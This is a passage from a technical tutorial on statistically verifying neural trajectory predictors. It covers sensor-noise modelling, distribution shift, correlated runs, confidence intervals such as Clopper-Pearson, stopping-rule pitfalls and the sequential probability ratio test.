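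Positioning can also fail altogether. On twelve outdoor tracks with distinctive surroundings, three of the four programs tested by Rønning and colleagues had typical errors between 0.09 and 0.23 metres. On 55 tracks chosen for their difficult surroundings, such as tunnels, each program had an average error of at least five metres on 21 to 43 of them. In the worst case, the error reached kilometres while the program reported an uncertainty of a few centimetres. A Gaussian distribution fitted to the easy tracks would almost never produce such errors. Large errors can account for most of p even when they are much rarer than this. If each displacement in the example above has an independent 1% chance of being wrong by several metres, 9.6% of histories contain at least one such error, and almost all of these histories lead to a violation.

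The noise model also needs to include missing readings. In *Beyond Lanes* (2026), which extracts vehicle tracks from video, the detector found 93% of the vehicles, and 97% of its detections were correct. The missed detections could be scattered or come in long stretches, for example when a truck hides a car. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which simulated a car following another vehicle, the length of the gaps affected the number of collisions much more than the share of readings that were missing.

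A chain with two states, "visible" and "hidden", can represent gaps of any average length. Suppose 7% of readings are missing in the long run. If they are missing independently, the chance that the last five readings before a forecast are all missing is 0.07⁵, about two in a million. If gaps last ten steps on average, an obstacle hidden at one step has a 90% chance of still being hidden at the next, and the chance of missing all five readings becomes 0.07 × 0.9⁴, or 4.6%. The sampler must also fill gaps the way the real software does. If the software repeats the last known position, the predictor receives several displacements of zero followed by one large jump.

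### Noise in training and noise in testing

Noise can enter the training data or the inputs sampled after training. Adding noise to the sampled inputs tests how the trained predictor behaves with a noisy sensor, whereas noise in the training data produces a different predictor.

A predictor with a single weight shows why. Suppose it forecasts the next displacement as w times the last one, and the obstacle in fact repeats its last displacement, so the correct weight is 1. The displacements vary around zero with a variance of 0.04. If training adds noise with a variance of 0.01 to the inputs, the weight with the smallest average squared error is

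w = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8

Training with noise leads to a smaller weight, which dampens the noise along with the signal. With noisy inputs, the average squared error of this predictor is 0.008, compared with 0.010 for a predictor with w = 1. With perfect inputs, it is 0.0016, compared with zero for the predictor with w = 1.

Kurtz and Lin use a single variance σ² for the noise in the training inputs, the training targets and the inputs for the final forecast. When they increased it, they confirmed higher success probabilities, and they concluded that predictions are robust to noise and even improve with it. But they trained a different network for each value of σ², and each network computed its own prediction ellipsoids. As they point out, noisier training data probably lead to higher uncertainty estimates and less precise predictions. The higher success probabilities may therefore come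 from larger ellipsoids, and they do not show that a given network is robust to sensor noise.

To separate the effect of noisy inputs from the effect of training with noise, the user can train one network without noise and one with noise, and check each on both clean and noisy inputs. All four checks should use the same error region. The user can then compare each network's results on clean and noisy inputs to see how sensitive it is to sensor noise, and compare the two networks on the same inputs to see the effect of training with noise.

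Kurtz and Lin's network learns during the flight, using measurements of the obstacle it is tracking. Each run therefore includes training, and the training data should contain sensor noise too. In a real flight, if the sensor mismeasures a displacement, the error is the same wherever the software uses that measurement. Their algorithm instead draws new noise for each training example and again for the forecast, which lets the network average out errors that would persist in reality.

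### When the conditions change

Suppose a check has established that p is at most 1% under D, and the drone later flies under slightly different conditions D′. The total variation distance t between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event:

t = max |D(A) − D′(A)|, taken over all events A

"The run contains a violation" is one of these events, so its probability can differ by at most t:

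|p − p′| ≤ t

With t = 0.05, a limit of 1% becomes a limit of 6%, and p′ can come close to that. If 95% of the obstacles under D′ still come from D and the other 5% are of a new kind for which the predictor always fails, p′ can be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%.

The bound holds for every predictor and every error region, but it is useful only if t is small compared with the limit. To ensure that a limit of 1% rises to no more than 2%, t must be at most 0.01. In the sensor example, ten exactly equal errors have probability zero under independent noise and probability one under a shared bias, so t = 1 and the bound allows any p′ up to 100%. Comparing only the resulting forecast errors reduces t to about 0.5, while p actually rises by about 0.32. But anyone who knows the distribution of the forecast errors under the new conditions can calculate p′ directly and doesn't need the bound.

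Estimating t from data is difficult when a history has 20 or more coordinates. In practice, a plausible value is more likely to come from an estimate of how often unfamiliar cases will occur, such as "at most one obstacle in 50 will be of a kind we have not recorded". If no event is more than c times as probable under D′ as under D, then p′ is also at most c × p. This bound is more helpful for small probabilities, since c = 2 raises a limit of 0.01% only to 0.02%. However, no finite c exists if the new conditions include anything that was impossible under the old ones.

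### Checking the assumptions

The noise model can be tested on sensor readings that have a more accurate reference, using the residuals (each reading minus its reference). If n residuals are independent, the calculated correlation between successive ones lies within about ±2/√n in 95% of cases. For 400 residuals this range is ±0.1, so a correlation of 0.5 would rule out independent noise.

This test can miss a shared bias, because the usual formula subtracts the recording's average, which removes the bias too. A more direct test adds up ten successive errors and compares the variance of such sums with the variance of single errors, over many recordings and without subtracting each recording's average. The ratio is 10 for independent errors and 100 for a bias that is constant within each recording. In the displacement example, this ratio alone determines the size of the forecast error.

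Errors in the reference data can distort such tests. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares the vehicle tracks in Waymo's dataset with separate aerial recordings. The software that tracks vehicles in the aerial video smooths their positions, which makes neighbouring errors similar. The study therefore measured errors in the distance travelled, using raw video frames to establish when each vehicle passed known control points. To estimate the error in the gap between two vehicles, it assumed that their errors were independent. This assumption overstates the error in the gap when the vehicles' errors are correlated because something affects both equally, such as a slight shift of the whole image, since the shared error cancels.

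Where no reference exists, Rønning and colleagues compare two estimates of the same position. If the estimates differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one is overconfident. For every pair of programs they compared on the easier tracks, the typical squared difference was at least 180 times what the stated uncertainties allow. The test assumes that the two errors do not tend to go in opposite directions. Agreement does not rule out overconfidence, because both programs may be making the same error.

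The data are often compatible with several noise models, in which case the user should repeat the check with each and report all the results. If p is 0.16% under one plausible model and 24% under another, measuring the sensor is a better use of money than further runs. Alternatively, the user can record the sensor's actual errors and add whole stretches of them to other histories, which preserves correlations, jumps and gaps without a formula. This requires the errors to be unrelated to the motion. Justo Miro and colleagues found annotation errors that grew with speed, so errors from a slow vehicle should not be added to the history of a fast one.

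No test before the flight can ensure that the assumptions will hold during it. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) check assumptions while the system is running. They developed their method for exhaustive verification of systems with neural controllers, but a statistical result depends on its assumptions in the same way. They first state which assumptions are sufficient for safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate, from the latest observations, the probability that it holds, and combine these estimates into one. A drone could have one monitor for the size of the sensor noise and another for the type of motion, and switch to a more cautious controller when the combined estimate gets too low.

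One way to combine the estimates is to multiply them, so if the two monitors give 0.7 and 0.6, the combined estimate is 0.42. As with the steps of a forecast, this is correct only if the assumptions are independent. They might not be, since fog could both degrade the sensor and change how other aircraft fly. The monitors must also be calibrated, so that an assumption holds in about 70% of the cases in which its monitor gives 0.7. In experiments with a simulated car on a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones. But calibration uses data too, and a monitor can be wrong in conditions that these data do not include.

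### Runs cut from one recording

Even with the right distribution, the runs must be independent. Overlapping pieces of one recording are not independent, and pieces that don't overlap may still have the same obstacle, sensor bias and weather.

Rønning and colleagues calculate how correlation between scans affects the 95% interval for a score averaged over 1,000 successive scans. The score has a standard deviation of one centimetre and a correlation of 0.99 from one scan to the next. Treating the scans as independent gives an interval of ±0.06 centimetres, but the correct interval is ±0.83 centimetres, 13 times as wide. The 1,000 scans contain about as much information as six independent ones.

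A similar calculation applies to counts of violations. Suppose a user cuts 20 pieces from each of 50 flights and finds violations in 3% of the 1,000 runs. If the correlation between the outcomes of two runs from the same flight is r, the variance of the estimate is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × r

With r = 0.2 this factor is 4.8, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 208 independent ones, and the approximate 95% margin grows from ±1.1 to ±2.3 percentage points. To get a valid interval, the user can take one randomly chosen piece per flight, which leaves only 50 runs. The user can also use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data with replacement to measure how much the estimate varies, but flights must be drawn whole. For a single long recording, Rønning and colleagues recommend the block bootstrap, which draws connected stretches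 longer than the range over which the errors are correlated.

If the sampler draws noise 100 times for each of 100 recorded histories, the 10,000 runs give a precise estimate of p for those histories. But the evidence about other obstacles still comes from only 100 examples, or fewer if several of the histories come from the same flight.

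## Estimating the probability from a fixed number of runs

Suppose a user has chosen the error region and the distribution D, run the predictor 1,000 times, and found a violation in 12 runs. The estimate of p is 1.2%. The width of the confidence interval depends on the formula, and some of the most common formulas give intervals that contain p less often than their stated confidence level.

### What a confidence interval promises

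The violation probability p is fixed but unknown, while the interval depends on which runs the sampler drew. A 95% confidence level means that if the user repeated the whole procedure many times with new runs, at least 95% of the intervals would contain p. The actual share of intervals that contain p is called the coverage. The allowed probability that an interval misses p is δ, here 5%.

Coverage can vary with p. Budde and colleagues call a procedure sound only if its coverage reaches the stated level for every value of p. Several popular formulas have the right coverage only on average over all p between 0 and 1. This average is of little use for a predictor, because any predictor safe enough to use in flight has a p close to 0, where the coverage of these formulas can be very poor.

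One can compute the coverage for a given p and n without simulation, because there are only n + 1 possible counts of violations. One finds the interval for each count, then adds up the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain p.

### Three intervals for the same count

The simplest sound interval comes from a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. Many papers call it the Hoeffding bound, after a later generalisation. Let K be the number of violations and p̂ = K/n the estimate. Markov's inequality, applied to the quantity e^(s(K − np)) for some positive s, gives

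Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · E[e^(s(K − np))] ≤ e^(−snε + ns²/8)

The second step holds because each run contributes a factor of at most e^(s²/8) to the expected value, whatever p is. The choice s = 4ε makes the right-hand side smallest and turns it into e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so each side gets half of δ, and the required number of runs is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

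With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043. The result is 1.2% plus or minus 4.3 percentage points, or 0 to 5.5%, since p can't be negative. The number of runs needed is proportional to 1/ε², so an accuracy of one percentage point takes 18,445 runs, and a tenth of a point takes more than 1.8 million.

Okamoto's bound gives the same interval width for every p, so the interval has to be wide enough for p = 50%, where counts vary most. The variance of a single run is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but 0.012 at 1.2%, about 21 times smaller.

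The Clopper-Pearson interval does, because it works with the binomial distribution itself. If p were 2.09%, a sample of 1,000 runs would contain 12 or fewer violations with a probability of only 2.5%. If p were 0.62%, it would contain 12 or more with a probability of 2.5%. The interval consists of all the values in between. For the true p, it can fail only if the count falls in the lowest 2.5% of the distribution or in the highest 2.5%, so its coverage is at least 95% for every p. The general formula is

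[ B(δ/2; K, n − K + 1), B(1 − δ/2; K + 1, n − K) ]

where B(u; a, b) is the u-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, a function that most statistics libraries include. The lower end is 0 if K = 0, and the upper end is 1 if K = n.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft prove in *What Are the Odds?* (2024) that for a given n this interval is widest when half of the runs contain a violation. A user can therefore calculate in advance how many runs are enough in the worst case. For an accuracy of one percentage point at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues give 9,701 runs, about half of Okamoto's number. If about 1.2% of those runs contain a violation, the accuracy improves to about 0.2 percentage points.

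Most textbooks start with a third interval, the normal or Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 12 violations in 1,000 runs, the 95% Wald interval runs from 0.53% to 1.87%. It is narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval only because it treats the binomial distribution as a symmetric bell curve and the estimated variance as the true one. When the sample contains no violations, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0. If p is 0.1%, this happens in 36.8% of all samples of 1,000 runs, so the interval contains p only about 63% of the time instead of 95%.

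| Formula (95%, 1,000 runs) | 12 violations | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto | 0 to 5.5% | 0 to 4.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.62% to 2.09% | 0 to 0.37% |
| Normal | 0.53% to 1.87% | 0 to 0 |

### When no run contains a violation

Good predictors often produce samples without a single violation, and for these a simple rule is enough. If the violation probability is p, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this is at most δ, the user can rule out p and every larger value:

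n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, 299 runs with no large error are enough to conclude that p is at most 1%, and 2,995 are enough for 0.1%. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit on p, which becomes impractical for very small limits. The exact counts come from the Clopper-Pearson interval for K = 0, with all of δ assigned to the upper end. The two-sided interval in the table assigns only half of δ to that end, so it needs 368 such runs for a limit of 1%.

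The 299 runs are not directly comparable with Okamoto's 18,445, which guarantee an accuracy of one percentage point for any p and any outcome. Okamoto's bound can also give a one-sided limit after a clean sample, but a limit of 1% then takes 14,979 runs, about 50 times as many as the exact binomial calculation needs.

However, the rule cannot be used if even one run has a violation. A predictor with p = 0.1%, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 299 runs. The user can allow for this by planning a larger sample, because at most one violation in 473 runs also supports a limit of 1%. The user has to choose the plan before the first run. Discarding a batch after a violation and starting again makes a bad predictor more likely to pass. If p is just above 1%, each batch of 299 runs has a 5% chance of containing no violations, but the chance that at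 least one of ten batches contains none is 40%.

### Which formulas and tools are sound

Budde and colleagues find a family of intervals unsound, including the normal, Wilson score, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals, all of which rely on the central limit theorem. Okamoto's bound and the Clopper-Pearson interval are sound. So are the Blyth-Still-Casella and Wang intervals, which are the shortest possible in a certain sense but take a lot of computation.

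Meggendorfer and colleagues state that the Wilson score interval with continuity correction reaches the required coverage for every p, but Budde and colleagues class it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. High confidence and a small p are the usual case for a predictor, and the interval needs almost the same number of runs as the alternative, so there is little reason to risk using it.

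Budde and colleagues also calculated coverage for 50 runs and a confidence level of 90%. The normal interval's coverage fell below 90% for many values of p. Coverage for Okamoto's bound was always above 98%, so the bound requires more runs than necessary for 90% confidence. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose coverage was always at least 90% but exceeded it by less than Okamoto's.

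Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers and found that many tools did not follow such advice. Of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs, five used a sound formula, and three of those used Okamoto's. Of the ten that determine the number of runs from a target accuracy, only two used a sound method, and both used Okamoto's bound. PRISM used an interval based on Student's t-distribution, which is also unsound for probabilities. Budde and colleagues' own tool, MODES, now uses Clopper-Pearson by default. Since the unsound defaults may persist in other versions, a user should check which formula a tool uses before quoting its interval.

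### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

UPPAAL SMC, another tool in the survey, used Clopper-Pearson intervals in both settings, but only its results for a fixed number of runs were sound. When the user specified an accuracy, the tool recomputed the interval after each run and stopped once it was narrow enough. This invalidates the confidence guarantee because samples with few violations give narrow intervals, so the tool tends to stop early when the estimate is too low.

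For example, suppose a user stops as soon as the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is at most one percentage point wide. The user stops after 368 runs if there are no violations, with an upper limit of 0.997%, and after 553 runs if there is one, with an upper limit of 1.003%. If p is 1.01%, both limits are too low. The first outcome has a probability of 2.4% and the second 1.4%, so the user reports too low a limit with a probability of 3.8%. With a fixed number of runs, the probability of this error would be at most 2.5%.

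Coverage can fall much further with other intervals. Budde and colleagues repeated their checks 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmark problems, where the task was to estimate an average rather than a probability. Stopping at the first sufficiently narrow normal interval gave only 72.3% coverage on the worst problem, against a target of 95%.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general result for all the usual intervals that contain the observed share, including Okamoto's and Clopper-Pearson. If the confidence level is high enough, there is some value of p for which a user who keeps checking forever will, with probability one, eventually get an interval that does not contain p. They also found that several published methods for Markov decision processes reuse the full confidence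 level at every check, which invalidates the proofs for those methods.

One remedy is to fix the times of the checks in advance and divide δ among them. The user might check after 1,000, 4,000, 9,000 runs and so on, with a failure probability that starts at 2.5% and halves at each check. By the union bound, the chance that any of the confidence intervals is wrong is then at most 5%, however many checks there are. But the checks must become less frequent. If they were evenly spaced, the logarithm of 1 over the failure probability for each check would grow in proportion to the number of runs, and the width of the confidence intervals would not shrink to zero.

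A confidence sequence allows a check after every single run. Kueffner and colleagues construct several, one of which works as follows:

1. Before each run, predict the probability of a violation from the runs so far.
2. After the run, take the probability that the prediction gave to the actual outcome, and divide it by the probability of that outcome under a candidate value q.
3. Multiply these ratios over all runs, and discard q if the product ever exceeds 1/δ.

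If q is the true value, the expected value of the product is 1 at every step. Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for whole sequences, then limits the chance that the product ever exceeds 1/δ to δ. With the simplest way of predicting, which initially treats all values of p as equally likely, the rule reduces to keeping q as long as

C(n, K) qᴷ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᴷ ≥ δ/(n + 1)

For 12 violations in 1,000 runs, this gives an interval of 0.30% to 3.09%, almost twice as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval. Getting an upper limit of 1% takes 984 runs without a violation, instead of 368. But the user can stop at any time for any reason. To decide only whether p is above or below a limit, the sequential probability ratio test is usually a better choice.

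### Using a rough first estimate

A user who wants a certain accuracy but doesn't want to plan for p = 50% can also work in two stages. A first sample gives a rough interval, which determines the size of the second. To make this sound, the user divides δ between the stages. Let α be the part for the rough interval and b the interval's upper end. If b is below one half, a bound based on work by Massart gives the number of runs for the second stage:

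n > (2 / (9ε²)) · ln(2 / (δ − α)) · (3b + ε)(3(1 − b) − ε)

Suppose the 1,000 runs with 12 violations are the first stage, with α = 1%. The 99% Clopper-Pearson interval gives an upper bound of 2.4% on p. For an accuracy of one percentage point with the remaining 4% error probability, the formula gives about 2,100 new runs. The user computes the final estimate from these alone. The two stages take about 3,100 runs in total, compared with 9,701 for Clopper-Pearson without a first stage and 18,445 for Okamoto. Budde and colleagues confirm that such schemes are sound and mention a variant that also uses Clopper-Pearson for the second stage.

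*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of this bound to neural networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Each run draws a set of weights, which gives an ordinary network, and then checks whether any input in a small region around a test image changes the output by more than a set amount. The estimated probability is over the weights alone, because the check covers every input in the region. In further experiments with larger networks or more classes, Cardelli and colleagues replaced the exhaustive check with known attack methods. A network may still fail on inputs that these attacks do not find, so those results apply only to the attacks they tried.

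Each run in the experiments requires solving a verification problem or carrying out an attack, so reducing the number of runs is worthwhile. With an accuracy of 7.5 percentage points and δ = 7.5%, the Okamoto formula requires 292 runs. The bound based on Massart's work reduces this to at most 171 if the rough interval lies entirely below 10%, and to 181 if it lies entirely above 90%. For probabilities between about 23% and 79%, the bound gives no improvement, and the algorithm still uses 292 runs.

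However, the algorithm recomputes the rough interval after every run, rather than once in a separate first stage, and stops as soon as it has done the number of runs that the latest interval requires. The 5% that Cardelli and colleagues set aside for the rough interval is enough for one interval but not for a series of them, so the guarantee they state does not follow. Fixing the size of the first stage, or replacing the rough interval with a confidence sequence, would correct this.

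### Measuring how large the errors are

A violation probability does not distinguish an error of 1.1 metres from one of 20 metres. If the sampler records the largest error of each run in metres instead of a yes or no, the same runs can show how large the errors get. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, extend statistical model checking in this way with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW). Let F(x) be the true probability that the error is at most x, and F̂(x) the share of runs in which it is. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

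Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

at every x simultaneously. This is the same width as in Okamoto's bound, 4.3 points for 1,000 runs, but Okamoto's bound covers only one error limit, which the user must choose beforehand. With DKW, the user can look at the data first and then read off the violation probability for half a metre, one metre and two metres, all with a joint confidence of 95%.

The inequality also gives intervals for quantiles. To estimate the 90% quantile, the error that 90% of runs do not exceed, the user sorts the 1,000 recorded errors. The true quantile lies between the 858th and the 943rd smallest, because 85.8% and 94.3% are the first shares of the runs to reach 90% minus Δ and 90% plus Δ. For the 99% quantile, 99% plus 4.3 points is more than 100%, so 1,000 runs give no upper limit. An upper limit requires a Δ of at most one point, which takes at least 18,445 runs.

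If only the 99% quantile matters, the zero-violation rule needs far fewer runs than DKW. The probability that all 299 errors fall below the true 99% quantile is at most 5%, so the largest of them is an upper limit for that quantile with 95% confidence. DKW needs many more runs because it covers every quantile at once.

Averaging over the tail, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, shows how bad the worst 1% of runs are, which the 99% quantile does not. Budde and colleagues average the lowest outcomes, because low values are the bad ones in their models. They tried this on a model with 17 billion states that counts the draws needed to collect a set of coupons. The interval for the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes was 4.56 to 10.14 draws after 100 runs, and 7.28 to 9.21 after 1,000.

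For forecast errors the tail of interest is at the other end, and there the method needs a known maximum. Suppose the worst 100 of 1,000 errors average 1.8 metres, the worst 57 average 2 metres, and no error can exceed 20 metres. DKW allows for the possibility that 4.3% of all runs have errors of 20 metres and that the sample happened to miss them. The upper limit for the average of the worst 10% is therefore

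(4.3 × 20 + 5.7 × 2) / 10 ≈ 9.7 metres

Most of this figure comes from the assumed maximum. Without that assumption, the sample puts no upper limit on the tail average, because an error too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to dominate the average. A tail average therefore gives little information about rare, extreme errors unless the sample is large or physics limits how far an obstacle can travel.

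### What 95% confidence does not mean

The 95% is the probability, before the runs, that the procedure will produce an interval containing p. It is not the probability that p lies in the interval from 0.62% to 2.09%, which either contains p or does not. Assigning a probability to p itself requires a prior distribution, which describes how likely each value was before the check. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals, which depend on a prior, because they see no way to justify one for general models.

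The difference can be large. Suppose a company checks 1,000 predictors with the 299-run rule. In 950 of them p is 1.1%, slightly too high, and the other 50 never fail. A predictor with p = 1.1% has a 3.7% chance of completing all 299 runs without a failure, so about 35 of the 950 pass, along with all 50 good ones. Fewer than 5% of the bad predictors passed, as intended, but about 35 of the 85 predictors that passed, or 41%, are bad.

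Selection causes a similar problem. If a developer checks 20 predictors and publishes only the interval of the one with the fewest violations, that predictor probably had a lucky sample, and the published interval's coverage can be well below 95%. Computing each of the 20 intervals at 99.75% confidence solves this, because the union bound then guarantees at least a 95% probability that all of them are correct, including the one the developer publishes.

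## Testing a threshold with as few runs as possible

Often the user only needs to know whether the success probability q is above a required value θ. To decide this, Younes and Simmons used the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) calls it the traditional choice in statistical model checkers.

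### Two hypotheses with a gap between them

No sample of reasonable size can tell q = 0.8001 from q = 0.7999. The user therefore chooses a half-width w and tests two hypotheses that lie apart:

H₀: q ≥ θ + w

H₁: q ≤ θ − w

The values in between form the indifference region, where the user accepts either verdict. The user also chooses two error rates, the allowed probability α of rejecting a predictor for which H₀ is true and the allowed probability β of accepting one for which H₁ is true. In the example below, θ = 0.8, w = 0.05 and α = β = 0.1, so the hypotheses are q ≥ 0.85 and q ≤ 0.75.

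### The stopping rule

The test compares how well the two edges of the indifference region explain the runs so far. After g good runs and b bad ones, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = (0.75ᵍ × 0.25ᵇ) / (0.85ᵍ × 0.15ᵇ)

A large Λ favours H₁ and a small one favours H₀. Taking logarithms turns the product into a running total that starts at zero and changes by a fixed amount after each run:

good run: ln(0.75 / 0.85) = −0.125

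bad run: ln(0.25 / 0.15) = +0.511

One bad run therefore cancels about four good ones.

The user rejects the predictor when Λ reaches an upper limit A and accepts it when Λ falls to a lower limit B. To find A, consider all the sequences of runs that end in rejection. Each of them is at least A times as probable under q = 0.75 as under q = 0.85. If α′ and β′ are the true error rates at the two edges, adding up these probabilities gives

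1 − β′ ≥ A α′

The same argument for the sequences that end in acceptance gives β′ ≤ B(1 − α′). Wald's limits treat both inequalities as equalities and put in the desired error rates:

A = (1 − β)/α

B = β/(1 − α)

In the example, A = 9 and B = 1/9, so the limits for the running total are ±2.197. The test accepts after 18 good runs in a row and rejects after five bad runs in a row. One early bad run raises the number of good runs needed for acceptance from 18 to 22.

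### How well the limits hold the error rates

The true error rates, α′ and β′, would equal α and β if the total always stopped exactly on a limit, but it usually goes past the limit. For example, the eighteenth good run takes the total from −2.128 to −2.253. The inequalities guarantee only that α′ is at most α/(1 − β), that β′ is at most β/(1 − α), and that α′ + β′ is at most α + β. In the example, either rate could be as high as 11.1%, but their sum is at most 20%.

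In practice both rates are often lower than intended. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking: An Overview*, give an example with an indifference region from 0.3 to 0.5, α = 20% and β = 10%. The guaranteed maxima are 22.2% and 12.5%, but 10,000 simulated tests gave error rates of only 17.5% and 8.2%. (Their overview attaches each verdict to the wrong limit, so a program that followed it literally would accept bad predictors and reject good ones.)

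A user who wants a strict guarantee can set the limits at 1/α and β instead. If H₀ is true, the probability that Λ ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. The same argument applied to 1/Λ limits the probability of the other error to β. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a limit of this kind to monitor control systems while they run. In the example, the limits move from ±2.197 to ±2.303, and acceptance takes 19 good runs in a row instead of 18.

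Such limits can be stricter than necessary. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) notes that the probability of crossing them is often much lower than the guarantee allows, and proposes calibrating the limit by simulation. This would take little compute for the SPRT, because the simulation only needs flips of a biased coin, not runs of the neural network.

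### How many runs to expect

The expected number of runs is the average total at the end of the test divided by the average change per run. If q = 0.85, the average change is

0.85 × (−0.125) + 0.15 × 0.511 = −0.0298

The test ends near −2.197 with probability 90% and near +2.197 with probability 10%, so the final total averages −1.758. Dividing this by −0.0298 gives about 59 runs. The table shows the same calculation for other values of q. The calculation ignores the jump past the limit, so the true average number of runs is slightly higher.

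| True q | Chance of acceptance | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | 24 |
| 0.90 | 99.4% | 35 |
| 0.85 | 90% | 59 |
| 0.80 | 47% | 75 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 52 |
| 0.70 | 1.6% | 32 |

The expected number of runs peaks at about 76, when q is just above 0.80. A test with a fixed number of runs needs roughly 103 for the same error rates, whatever q is. The saving matters most when each run takes a lot of money or computation. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts the SPRT to check whether a new version of an AI agent has become worse, where each trial costs between $0.01 and $1.00. Kurtz and Lin's predictor has to train during each run, which takes a lot of computation.

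The SPRT has the smallest average sample of all sequential tests at the two edges of the indifference region, but not between them. With α = β = 0.1%, the example takes about 232 runs on average at q = 0.85 but about 750 near q = 0.80, where a fixed-size test would need only about 600. *SReach* (2014), a checker for systems that combine continuous and discrete behaviour, describes the SPRT as having the smallest average sample without mentioning this restriction. A single test can take far more runs than average, so the user can set a maximum and report the result as inconclusive if the test reaches it.

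The number of runs also depends strongly on the width of the indifference region. If w is 0.025 instead of 0.05, a perfect predictor needs 36 runs instead of 18. At the upper edge of the region, which is now q = 0.825, the expected number of runs rises from 59 to about 231.

If θ + w = 1, the predictor never fails under H₀, so a single violation refutes H₀. The SPRT then has a fixed sample size and stops early only after a violation. With a lower edge of 0.99 and β = 5%, accepting H₀ takes 299 runs without a violation, the same number as in the zero-violation rule.

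### What a verdict rules out

Acceptance at θ = 0.8 is evidence that q is above 0.75, with an error rate of about 10%. It does not establish that q is at least 0.8, because the test limits the probability of acceptance only for predictors with q at or below 0.75. For example, a predictor with q = 0.78 does not meet the requirement, but the test accepts it about 27% of the time. Similarly, rejection is evidence that q is below 0.85.

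If 80% is a strict minimum, the user should put the lower edge of the region there, for example with θ = 0.85 and w = 0.05. A predictor then needs a q of about 0.90 to pass with a probability of 90%. A narrower region would reduce this margin but take more runs.

### Several thresholds

Users often test several thresholds in turn to find the highest one that a predictor passes. Suppose they test 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with new runs each time, keeping w = 0.05 and α = β = 0.1. If q is 0.75, the first test should accept and the second should reject, but each has about a 10% chance of being wrong. The third has only about a 0.5% chance of being wrong, because 0.75 is far below its indifference region. The probability of at least one wrong verdict is therefore about 19%.

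The chance of at least one mistake can grow further when the verdicts concern different predictors or noise levels, because every q may then lie at the edge of its region. With ten independent verdicts, each with an error probability of 10%, that chance is 65%. Readers of a table of verdicts such as Kurtz and Lin's need to allow for this.

Dividing the error rates by the number of tests keeps the overall probability of a mistake within the original limit, by the union bound, except for a small inaccuracy because Wald's limits are inexact. For three tests and a total of 10%, each test has an error rate of 3.3%. In the example with θ = 0.8, this raises the expected number of runs at q = 0.85 from 59 to about 106.

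If all the tests concern the same q and only wrong acceptances are dangerous, the user needs fewer runs by starting with the lowest threshold, moving upwards, and stopping at the first rejection. Any wrong acceptance then requires wrongly accepting the lowest threshold that the predictor should fail. This has a probability of at most β, so β does not have to be divided among the tests. Starting at the top and moving down until a threshold is accepted does not have this advantage, because each threshold that is too high adds another chance of a wrong acceptance.

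### SOCRATES: a general engine for neural networks

*SOCRATES* (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020) builds the SPRT into an open-source platform for analysing neural networks. The platform reads different kinds of networks, including LSTMs, in a common format. The user states a property of the form "every input that meets condition A produces an output that meets condition B" and chooses θ, w, α and β. One engine draws random inputs, discards those that do not meet condition A, and updates the likelihood ratio after each remaining input. Another engine uses optimisation to search for a counterexample.

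Random variables in this property language represent only network inputs. A user could compare a predictor's outputs with one recorded future, but drawing a new true future in each run would require extending the language.

Pham and colleagues tested a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The property they checked was that the first of the network's five outputs is never the largest for a certain range of inputs. With θ = 0.95, w = 0.005 and α = β = 0.05, the test accepted after 300 samples. They conclude that the property holds with probability at least 0.955, but the result is evidence only against values of 0.945 and below. A network with q = 0.95 would pass about half the time.

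They also point out that acceptance does not prove the property, and the optimisation engine found a counterexample in less than a second. The random samples probably contained one already, because at these settings the test accepts after 280 samples if all are good and after exactly 300 if one is bad.

In a larger experiment, Pham and colleagues applied both engines to 2,494 tasks, each a network paired with a property. They ran the SPRT at three thresholds, again with w = 0.005 and α = β = 0.05.

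| Threshold θ | Accepted | Rejected | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2,368 | 126 | 41 min |
| 0.95 | 2,341 | 153 | 42 min |
| 0.99 | 2,280 | 214 | 44 min |

The time hardly depends on the threshold because, for a network that almost never fails, the number of runs depends mainly on w. If no run fails, the test accepts after 265 runs at the lowest threshold and 292 at the highest.

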